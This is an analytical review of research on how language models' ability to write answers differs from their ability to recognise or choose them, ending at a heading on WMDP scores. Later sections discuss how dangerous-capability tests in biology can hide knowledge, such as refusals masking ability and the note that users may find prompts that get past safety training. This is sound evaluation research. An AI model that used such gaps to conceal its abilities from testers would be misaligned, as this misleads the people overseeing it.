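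The stages appeared in the expected order. Models often could neither write nor check answers about older events, or could only check them, but they could usually do both for recent events. They reached the final stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

The average results are less clear. The table shows them for all three kinds of question, with the models on a low reasoning setting. Checking accuracy is the average of how often a model accepted the true number and how often it rejected the false one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column, which is not in the paper, corrects this accuracy for guessing between two options, so 50% becomes 0.

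| Model | Writing (%) | Checking (%) | Checking, corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 73 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 34 |

The paper subtracts each model's writing score from its checking score, without correcting for guessing, and concludes that the gap is wider in smaller models, which learn from larger ones. By that measure, GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap, at 39 points, although it checks answers less accurately than a coin toss would. After correcting for guessing, the other five models have average gaps of at most 4 points in either direction. We would expect averages like these if models had to guess when checking a number they could not write.

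In some periods, though, the gap is too large for guessing to explain. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 wrote the exact score half the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected the false one 88% of the time. Its average accuracy at checking scores was 84%, or 68% when corrected for guessing, which is still 18 points higher than its accuracy at writing them. Part of this difference may arise because the model learned only roughly how some games ended. If it learned only that the home team won narrowly, it can't write the exact score, but it can reject a false score with a wide margin.

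### Knowledge in a model's internal states

GPT-5.4 shows that it recognises a score by what it replies when someone asks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that a model's output doesn't show, which they call hidden knowledge. They measure how well a model knows a fact by scoring candidate answers and comparing every correct candidate with every wrong one:

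K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

K depends on how the researcher scores the answers. External scores come from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer or the probability that it replies "correct" when asked to judge the answer. Internal scores come from hidden states, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output probabilities. If an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge by this definition.

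The researchers trained a probe, a small program separate from the language model, to score answers using the model's hidden states. The model reads a question with a candidate answer, and the probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers set the weights using 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, each paired with one correct and one wrong answer the model had generated. They removed questions that overlapped with the test questions so that the probe could not learn the test answers.

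Researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Each model wrote 1,000 candidate answers per question, and the researchers added the reference answer if it was missing. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
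|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranks higher in three pairs by the model's probability of writing it, in five by the model's own judgment, and in all eight by the probe. But the probe scored no candidate above 0.5, so a yes-or-no checker that used the probe with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both correct answers. K measures only the order of the answers, while a checker needs scores that fall on the right side of its cut-off.

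For every model and every type of question, the probe gave a higher K than the best external score. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row probably has less than a 0.3% chance of success per attempt. Under stricter conditions, including a calculated probability below 1% for the true answer, the share was still 7.2%.

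All 1,000 attempts were wrong for 56% of the questions, and the probe ranked the true answer first in only about one in six of those. Some of these successes may be luck. A random score would rank one true answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time, though many questions probably had more than four wrong candidates.

The models' failure to write the correct answers was the bigger obstacle. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 attempts raised average accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% for a single greedy answer. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

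### Why a probe differs from a question

When a tester asks a model whether an answer is correct, the model produces the reply itself, and any user could get it the same way. A probe's score is instead calculated by the researcher, who needs the correct answers to other questions to set up the probe. A high K from a probe shows that the hidden states contain information that separates correct from wrong answers, but not that the model can use that information when it picks its next word. A probe's success is therefore not evidence that the model would pass a choice test. When Gemma judged the candidates for the Volvo question, it gave "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same probability of being correct.

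A probe may also respond to the wording of an answer instead of its truth. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible text predicted whether models' answers were correct at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, so a probe gained nothing from recognising easy questions. But in the 9% of cases described above, the true answer came from a database and the wrong ones all came from the model, so a difference in style could have helped the probe.

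*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also includes a test without such clues, in which an ant moves across a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. The wrong positions are the true end points of other paths, so identifying them requires following the moves. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output probabilities 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden states can therefore contain more information than the output shows, even when the wording contains no clues to the answer.

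### What happens when researchers remove half of a model's weights

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied answers that models could write before pruning but not after. Developers sometimes prune a model, removing some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it takes less computing power to run. In the main experiment, the researchers removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, choosing those that WANDA, a standard pruning method, rates as least important.

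The model answered the same 200 questions from the TyDiQA collection in each of nine languages before and after pruning. It wrote answers using greedy decoding and chose among four options using likelihood scoring. Every prompt included a passage for the model to consult, so this was mainly a test of reading, unlike the tests of memory above.

To see what pruning changed, the researchers looked only at questions that the original model got right in both formats. After pruning, 28.1% of these had become recognition-only items. The rate was 38.7% for Mistral-7B and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, and Qwen3-8B had a similar 31.9% on a second collection of questions. For Qwen3-8B on TyDiQA, the rate ranged from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali. Lucky guesses can't explain most of these items. If the pruned model had lost the answers and guessed among four options, it would have got about three questions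 wrong in both formats for every recognition-only item, but it got few wrong in both.

The gap between choosing and writing was already large before pruning. The original Qwen3-8B chose the correct answer 90.0% of the time, and it wrote a correct answer 46.9% of the time on the half of the questions where the researchers also tried repeated sampling. Pruning lowered the choice score by 3.2 points and the writing score by 9.1, widening the gap by roughly 6 points. In smaller Qwen3 models, pruning harmed choosing at least as much as writing, and only the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters kept most of their choice scores. But Phi-3-mini is smaller than both and had the highest rate of recognition-only items, so this pattern may not hold outside the Qwen3 family.

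Several results suggest that pruning made the correct answers less likely without removing them. In the recognition-only items, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among all possible next tokens, and greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token. When the researchers instead sampled ten answers per question, at least one was correct for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after, although a user would still have to work out which of the ten was right.

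Strict grading probably accounts for some of the apparent damage from pruning. A written answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference text. In the paper's main example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but agrees with the first, and the grader marked it wrong. When the researchers put one example question and answer into the prompt, the loss from pruning shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example came from another question, so it showed the model what kind of answer to give without supplying the missing answers.

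### Lack of ability, or failure to elicit it

A tester can check whether a model is unable to write an answer by changing the prompt or the sampling without giving the model any information about the answer. If the model then writes the answer, it already had the ability, and the original prompt or sampling failed to elicit it. If no change works, the model probably lacks the ability, but the tester can never try every prompt.

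The simplest change is to give the model more attempts. Ten attempts recovered almost everything that Qwen3-8B's greedy answers had lost to pruning, so most of that loss was a failure to elicit answers the model could still produce. In the extreme cases found by Gekhman and colleagues, 1,000 attempts were not enough. However, they used one prompt for each model and asked for only the answer, so the models could not reason first.

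Reasoning can make a large difference to whether a model recalls facts it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, which doesn't contain the answer. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions without the article, two asking where Oasis first played and two asking which band first played at the Boardwalk. The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored at least 95% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

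When reasoning models could think before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning adds no outside information, so the models were already able to produce the recovered answers. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed, but when given answer options, models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones.

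The definitions exaggerate how much models store but can't recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would be counted as storing 99% of facts but knowing only 66%. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the actual exaggeration is smaller. The exaggeration also can't explain the gains from reasoning, because models had to pass the same four tests with and without reasoning.

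Davidson and colleagues found no such benefit. Raising the reasoning setting from low to medium left GPT-5.4's writing accuracy at 45%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 65% to 64%. But the low setting already allowed some reasoning, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. The type of fact may also matter. Generating other facts about a band may help a model produce the name of the band's first venue, but few other facts would help it produce an exact basketball score.

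A hint can show where generation fails. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But the hint also reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known the answer.

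To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers also gave four of the models a wrong start for each question. This start came from an answer of the same type, and the model had originally assigned it about the same probability as the correct start. For the Olympic question, it could be the "L" of London. They used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely first tokens. The models continued the correct start with more confidence than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence of some recognition, but on many questions the models showed no sign of it.

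The models could reach many of these answers without a hint. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned and answered 16 times, it got at least one correct answer for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues also had the same model try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it was most confident about, but this helped little because the model was usually more confident about its original wrong answer.

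Another test would be to train a model briefly on writing answers to unrelated questions. If it then wrote answers that it had previously only recognised, the training must have changed how it responds, because it taught the model nothing about those facts. If only further training on the facts themselves helped, the model probably lacked the ability before. The results for the invented facts fit this second pattern, since models that could only check a fact, even with the chance to reason before answering, usually learned to write it after more passes through the same sentences. However, the models may have been able to write an answer before it became their usual reply. Sampling many answers at that stage would show whether they could.

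## Models that write what they cannot judge

Models can sometimes write a correct answer but fail to choose it from a list, even though choosing is commonly thought to be easier than writing. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023, final version 2024), West, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a story in which Austin has a rough day at work, decides to go to the bar and has a drink. When asked why Austin did this, GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax after a hard day. When given the options "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it chose "go to the bar", which describes Austin's action rather than his reason for it.

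West and colleagues think this reflects a general difference between models and people. Developers train models directly to reproduce text, including text by experts, so a model may learn to write like an expert without the understanding a person would need. For a task t, they state the hypothesis as:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is a score for writing, u is a score on a test of understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a person who writes as well as the model will understand the task clearly better than the model does.

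The hypothesis is about how models compare with people, so it can be true even if models are better at choosing than at writing. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable answers 85% of the time, but the person chooses correctly 97% of the time and the model 90%. The model is worse than the person at choosing, as the hypothesis predicts, but its choice score still overstates how often it writes an acceptable answer.

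### Two tests of understanding

West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 collections of questions, including summaries, dialogue, reading comprehension and common sense. In what they call the selective test, a model writes an answer to a question and separately picks one from a list. Crowd workers decided whether each written answer was acceptable. On 10 of the collections, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on 7.

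The gap between GPT-4 and people widened when the wrong options were harder to rule out. On XSum, a collection of BBC news summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones came from other articles. When the wrong ones were subtly incorrect summaries of the same article, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people stayed accurate.

In the interrogative test, a model answers questions about a text it has written. For example, it gets a summary, writes an article to match, and then picks the best summary of its own article from a list. The researchers used only texts that people had accepted as correct. The models still made frequent mistakes, and people answered the same questions more accurately.

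The researchers also wrote some questions by hand about GPT-4's stories. In one story, three friends find treasure and report it to the town authorities. GPT-4 said that a reader would expect this, then called it the most surprising part of the story. Other examples are less convincing. In a story about building a house, two friends put up the walls and roof and the third does the plumbing. GPT-4 said the plumbing came after the walls. The researchers marked this wrong because plumbing usually goes inside walls, but the story gives no order. The researchers picked these examples because GPT-4 had failed on them, so the examples don't show how often it fails.

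For images, West and colleagues tested generation and discrimination with different models. Midjourney drew pictures from captions, and OpenCLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a caption, chose between a correct picture and a wrong one. The wrong picture was either a good picture of another caption (easy) or a failed attempt at the same caption (hard). The table gives success rates in percent for captions from four collections.

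| Captions | Midjourney draws a match | OpenCLIP, easy wrong picture | OpenCLIP, hard wrong picture | People, hard wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0 | 100 | 63.5 | 85.7 |
| PaintSkill | 80.4 | 99.7 | 70.8 | 98.6 |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2 | 100 | 69.0 | 94.0 |
| DrawBench | 62.6 | 100 | 69.0 | 100 |

Choosing looks easier than drawing on all four collections when the wrong pictures are easy to rule out, but harder on three of them when the wrong pictures are hard to rule out. The paper's main choice score averages the two results, so it depends on how the researchers mixed easy and hard items. The drawing score is also generous, because Midjourney makes four pictures per caption and succeeds if at least one fits. If each picture fitted 38% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the four would fit 85% of the time. The people in the study drew nothing, and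 the researchers assumed they would draw worse than Midjourney.

### Two percentages on different scales

The language results have a similar weakness. A question may have many acceptable written answers, and any that at least two of three crowd workers accepted counted as a success, whereas a multiple-choice answer had to match the single reference answer. GPT-4's written explanation of Austin's behaviour mentioned relaxing, unwinding and escaping from stress, any of which would probably have satisfied the workers. The only multiple-choice option counted as correct was the rather odd phrase "settle down". If a model writes acceptable answers to 90 questions out of 100 and picks the reference answer on 85, the difference could come entirely from five questions where a second option was defensible.

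The workers rated both human and GPT-4 answers as mostly correct, and when they had to pick one, they often preferred GPT-4's because it was longer, more elegant or more informative. If the standard is so lenient that nearly every answer passes, equal writing scores are weak evidence that people and models write equally well.

The best defence of the study is that people faced the same two standards. If the choice test is stricter, it is stricter for everyone, and the researchers can still compare people with models on each test separately. That answers the objection about scales, but the human scores have other problems. The writing score for people is the share of the collections' reference answers that the workers accepted, whereas the choice score comes from the workers' own choices, so the two scores measure different people. The choice score also uses the majority vote of three workers.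 If each worker is independently right 85% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. Some of GPT-4's disadvantage at choosing may come from this vote.

GPT-4's 19% score on XSum exaggerates how badly it judges summaries in general. Each question offered one correct summary and three wrong ones, so guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries itself, from source texts in which the researchers had swapped up to two names or other details, so they were fluent but contained one or two errors. The correct option was the original BBC summary. Tam and colleagues had to cut unsupported details from about 90% of such summaries when they built FIB, so GPT-4 may sometimes have had good reason to reject the BBC summary. It may also have preferred its own style. The questions were still answerable, since people reliably picked the BBC summary.

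West and colleagues also report that choosing and writing are more tightly linked in people than in GPT-4. They plotted each task's writing score against its choice score, and the line through the human points was steeper. A steeper line doesn't necessarily mean a tighter link, because points can scatter widely around it. There were at most 13 points, and for XSum the plot uses the scores with hard wrong options, so one very low score could have changed GPT-4's line considerably. Each point is also a task rather than an individual, so the plot shows whether tasks with high writing scores tend to have high choice scores, not whether better writers are better choosers.

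### Choosing among one's own answers

Trivia questions avoid part of the problem with standards, because most have one correct answer. In *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation*, Juhyun Oh and colleagues (2024) had four models answer questions from TriviaQA and grade answers to the same questions. The models were less accurate at grading than at answering, which is surprising because a guess is much more likely to be right in grading. Sometimes, though, the models correctly graded answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves.

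In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Dongwei Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of the answers a model writes with that of the answers it picks from several of its own, much as Saunders and colleagues had done in 2022. Across several open and commercial models, the picked answers were not reliably more accurate.

A model can gain from choosing among its own answers only when they differ in quality. Suppose it writes four answers to each of 100 questions. On 45 questions all four are right, on 25 all four are wrong, and on 30 two are right and two are wrong. Picking at random gives an accuracy of 60%, and picking perfectly gives 75%. A model that picks a right answer on two-thirds of the mixed questions, well above the 50% expected by chance, reaches only 65% overall.

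A model's own wrong answers are also harder for it to reject than most other distractors, because whatever caused it to write the mistake often still affects its choice. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Toronto is the capital of Canada. It will write "Toronto", and it will pick "Toronto" if that is one of the options. But if the options are Ottawa, Washington and London, it may well pick Ottawa because the other two are capitals of other countries. The model's answers also tend to share a style and length, so superficial clues help less than they do with distractors from another source.

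Not all mistakes persist in this way. A model that makes a random slip in a long multiplication may get it right the second time and reject its first result. A model has the most difficulty rejecting its own errors when they come from something it has learned wrongly or from a method it will use again.

### Reasoning models that reject their own failed answers

*Chronologic*, the benchmark of English writing from 1831 to 1930, produced a result that looks like the opposite of the paradox. Each of its 866 questions, which come from 187 historical texts, specifies a context. In one, the model must say what can be affirmed about the fate of the soul after death, in an answer that could have appeared in *The Theosophical Forum*, a religious periodical, in 1903. Underwood and colleagues had models write answers. A model from Anthropic's Claude family then compared these with authentic answers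 and, on harder questions, with wrong ones too, which gave each model-written answer a score between 0 and 1.

For each answer that scored below 0.5, the researchers then asked the model that had written it to choose between that answer and the authentic one. Every reasoning model they tested picked the authentic answer more often than its own, with accuracies from 71% to 84%, or 42% to 68% after correcting for guessing between two options. The models had already failed to write good answers to these questions, so most of the questions they got right here are recognition-only items. Underwood and colleagues therefore decided not to use multiple choice as a substitute for writing.

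The models may have recognised that their answers were poor, or only that a language model had written them. In a separate informal trial, Claude Opus 5 examined sentences offered as fashion writing from an American magazine of 1871. It identified one as machine-written because the sentence described a sleeve at length without naming a fabric, while a real fashion writer would have told readers which fabric to ask for. That is a good criticism of the content as well as a clue to who wrote it. But nearly all the models tested had a recognisable style. On a scale where 100 means a classifier can't tell the answers from authentic period prose, GPT-6 Astra scored 23.7. A model could use this style to reject its own answer beside a genuine text, but it would be little help in picking the best of the model's own drafts.

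The benchmark also ranks models very differently by likelihood than by writing. The base version of Talkie-1930, the model trained on pre-1930 text, ranked first among seven open models by likelihood, both overall and on each main type of question. The table shows two of those types: filling gaps in a text and writing a passage for a given context. The likelihood columns give the percentage of questions on which the authentic answer had the highest probability, and the writing columns give scores out of 100. Qwen's writing scores come from its instruction-tuned version.

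| Model | Likelihood, gaps | Likelihood, passages | Writing, gaps | Writing, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 23.8 | 6.3 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 65.6 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | 91.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 |

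The recent reasoning models write far better than Talkie, but they have no likelihood scores, so the table can't show whether Talkie would have beaten them on that test. The disagreement between the two tests is visible only for the open models, and it depends on the type of question. Qwen leads at filling gaps, but Talkie's instruction-tuned version leads on passages, by a statistically significant margin under the researchers' 11-point threshold. Some of Talkie's low writing scores, such as the base version's 1.5 on gaps, probably reflect trouble following instructions.

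Underwood and colleagues argue that the two tests support different uses. A historian comparing how likely a statement was in 1870 and in 1910 needs a model whose probabilities match the writing of each period, while a student who wants to talk to an imitation Victorian needs a model that can produce one suitable reply, even if it has to reason at length first.

### Did reasoning training reverse the pattern?

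Underwood and colleagues contrast their result with the claim by West and colleagues that models learn to write more effectively than they learn to understand. They suggest that the difference may arise because imitating historical prose is an unusual task that is much easier to criticise than to do, or because training in reasoning has changed the balance between writing and judging.

The two findings don't strictly conflict. West and colleagues found that models are worse than people at choosing between options. *Chronologic* has no human scores, so a reasoning model could reject 80% of its failed answers and still be a worse judge than a person who writes equally well. The two tests also offered different kinds of options. GPT-4 had to find a human summary among three GPT-4 summaries with small factual errors, while the reasoning models compared an authentic historical text with an answer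 that another model had already judged poor.

GPT-4's results on another task show that the kind of task matters even without reasoning training. West and colleagues asked it to write texts that met exact conditions, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text met the conditions than at meeting them. West and colleagues suggest that precise conditions are easy to check but hard to satisfy while writing. A year earlier, Saunders and colleagues had also found that models could pick the better of two of their own answers on most tasks.

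Reasoning may still have contributed. A model that can compare two texts point by point before answering should judge them better than one that must answer at once. But reasoning also improves what a model writes, and Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers on other kinds of task. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to test a model on the same questions and options before and after reasoning training, and score both skills by the same standard. Newer models also still fail in the other direction, as the production-only items in *LongAudioSpan* show.

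### Judging research proposals

Current models also judge poorly when experts cannot quickly settle which answer is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, with the help of a program that gave it paper summaries and filtered its drafts. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

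The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%, where guessing would give 50%. If the 92 pairs were independent, guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

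The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, so some of their errors came from failing to apply the researchers' criteria.

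The label for each pair also records which proposal experts preferred, not which project succeeded. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time when their judgments weren't selected for confidence. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that both people and models had too little chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and according to the commenter, Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. More reasoning did seem to help Fable 5, whose accuracy was 48% on its lowest reasoning setting and 60% on its highest.

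A low score on *TASTE* doesn't show that a model writes bad proposals. The two scores in every pair differ by at least two points, so the preferred proposal scored at least 3 out of 5. A score of 1 means comparable to typical language model output, and 5 means comparable to a proposal by a full-time AI safety researcher. Opus 4.6, with its supporting program, therefore wrote some proposals that at least one confident expert rated well above typical model output, even though models including Opus 4.6 could not reliably pick them out. But the pairs come from a selected set, so they don't show how good its average proposal is.

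Weak judgement does limit what a model can gain by choosing among its own drafts. If it writes ten proposals, one of them excellent, and chooses no better than chance, it will choose the excellent one only a tenth of the time, though a researcher who reads all ten could still find it.

Models may do better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It is newer than the models in *TASTE*, so the comparison can't show that the same model designs experiments well but predicts experts' preferences poorly. It does show that poor scores at predicting those preferences don't indicate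 how well current models design experiments.

Models are also better at some parts of research than others. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

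## Choice tests of dangerous knowledge, bias and opinions

When a choice test overstates what a model can write, the result can be unneeded caution if the test is meant to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but false assurance if it is meant to show that the model has a useful one. Suppose a model can write correct answers to 40% of a set of questions but chooses correctly on 65%, and a company acts on any score above 50%. If the questions are about biological weapons, the company adds safeguards that the model may not need yet. If they are about running a power grid, the company relies on a model that gets most answers wrong when it isn't given options.

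EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, reports a gap of this kind. Leading models got about 83% to 86% of its multiple-choice questions right. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on open-ended questions, and the top models got 46% to 71% of the expert-level ones right. A power company that relied on the multiple-choice scores would greatly overestimate how often these models answer its engineers' questions correctly.

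The usual argument for using choice tests to measure dangerous abilities is that a low score is reassuring, even if a high score proves little. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) takes this view after reviewing the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. The argument works only if the model finds choosing easier than writing on the questions involved. Production-only items, which a model can answer in writing but not by choosing, are exceptions. Even a few could matter, because someone who wants to do harm may need only a few answers.

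Some choice formats are also harder than writing an answer. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio, covers problems in laboratory work. In the format SecureBio recommends, the model is given four to ten statements and must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Ho and Berg note that this is harder for models than answering in their own words. A model fails the whole question if it misjudges one statement, so a model that scores low in this format may still be able to write correct answers.

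### Laboratory questions without the options

ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure altered to include a serious error, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. The original questions are multiple choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require short written answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's safety tests, this change makes the test harder and more realistic. A scientist whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of four possible fixes that is known to include a correct one.

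Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the rewritten questions. Their median score was 42%, and what OpenAI calls their consensus score was 54%. In early 2025, GPT-4.5 got 18% right, o1 got 24%, and deep research, an OpenAI research agent, got 28%. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3, the best model that August, still scored below the median expert.

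GPT-4.5 did much better relative to experts when it was given answer options. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, it scored 72%, above the 63% that marked the 80th percentile of experts. On two short-answer tests, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, it scored below the expert baselines. The tests contain different questions, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference. OpenAI does not report GPT-4.5's score on the original multiple-choice versions of the 108 ProtocolQA questions, which would have isolated the effect of the options.

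By September 2026, experts no longer outscored models on every short-answer test. The table gives percentage scores for the four tests of laboratory skills in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The expert level is the score OpenAI treats as a warning threshold.

| Test | Format | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct | Expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | Pick all true statements | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
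| Practical laboratory knowledge | Multiple choice | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | Short answer | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

On ProtocolQA, Astra scores close to the median expert but below OpenAI's threshold of 54%. The threshold is unchanged, but the Astra card describes it as the 80th percentile of the experts' scores instead of their consensus score. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra scores well above the threshold. For that test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and introduced errors. Ho and Berg criticise ProtocolQA because its errors are artificial and because anyone misusing a model could look up the correct published procedure. TroubleshootingBench partly addresses that criticism. With three of the four scores above their thresholds, OpenAI decided to treat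 Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution.

The virology scores show how a change of format can hide progress. GPT-4.5 got 56% on an earlier version of this test, where people averaged 40% and each question required picking a single option. Astra got a similar score, 55.8%, when it had to find every true statement, a format in which expert virologists average only 22.1%.

### Refusals, ability and disposition

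A model's ability is what it can write under favourable conditions, and its disposition is what it tends to write in ordinary use. Tests of dangerous knowledge are mainly meant to measure ability, because a user may find a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. When a model refuses to answer, the tester learns about its disposition but not its ability.

Choice tests used to have the advantage of measuring dangerous knowledge that a model refused to write out. Before safety training, GPT-4.5 scored between 0% and 59% on long written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat. After safety training, it scored 0% on all five because it refused to answer. Its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology barely changed, from 83% to 85%. Someone who saw only the written scores after training might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

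Astra also refuses multiple-choice questions. On the test of practical laboratory knowledge, its score rises from 63.3% to 90.0% when OpenAI counts refusals as correct, a difference equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions. Without this adjustment, Astra would seem to know less than GPT-4.5, which scored 72%. The higher score is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong. Leaving those questions out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%.

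Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by running some tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests, but even this version occasionally refuses. In 2026, Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 with a choice test, long tasks, and exercises in which experts worked with the model. The model scored 0.58 on the VCT, again well above the experts' average, and 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 on these tasks notable.

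The exercises with experts revealed weaknesses that a choice test, with its prewritten answers, would have missed. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others kept working with the wrong results. Anthropic concluded that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training but could not replace the few world-leading specialists.

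Companies differ in how much they rely on closed questions. Ho and Berg estimated in June 2025 that automatically graded benchmarks of closed questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists both multiple-choice benchmarks and open-ended assessments by experts. SecureBio, an outside tester, also combines benchmarks with open-ended assessment. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a set of benchmarks followed by manual, open-ended exploration of the model's behavior.

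### Does a lower WMDP score mean that the knowledge is gone?

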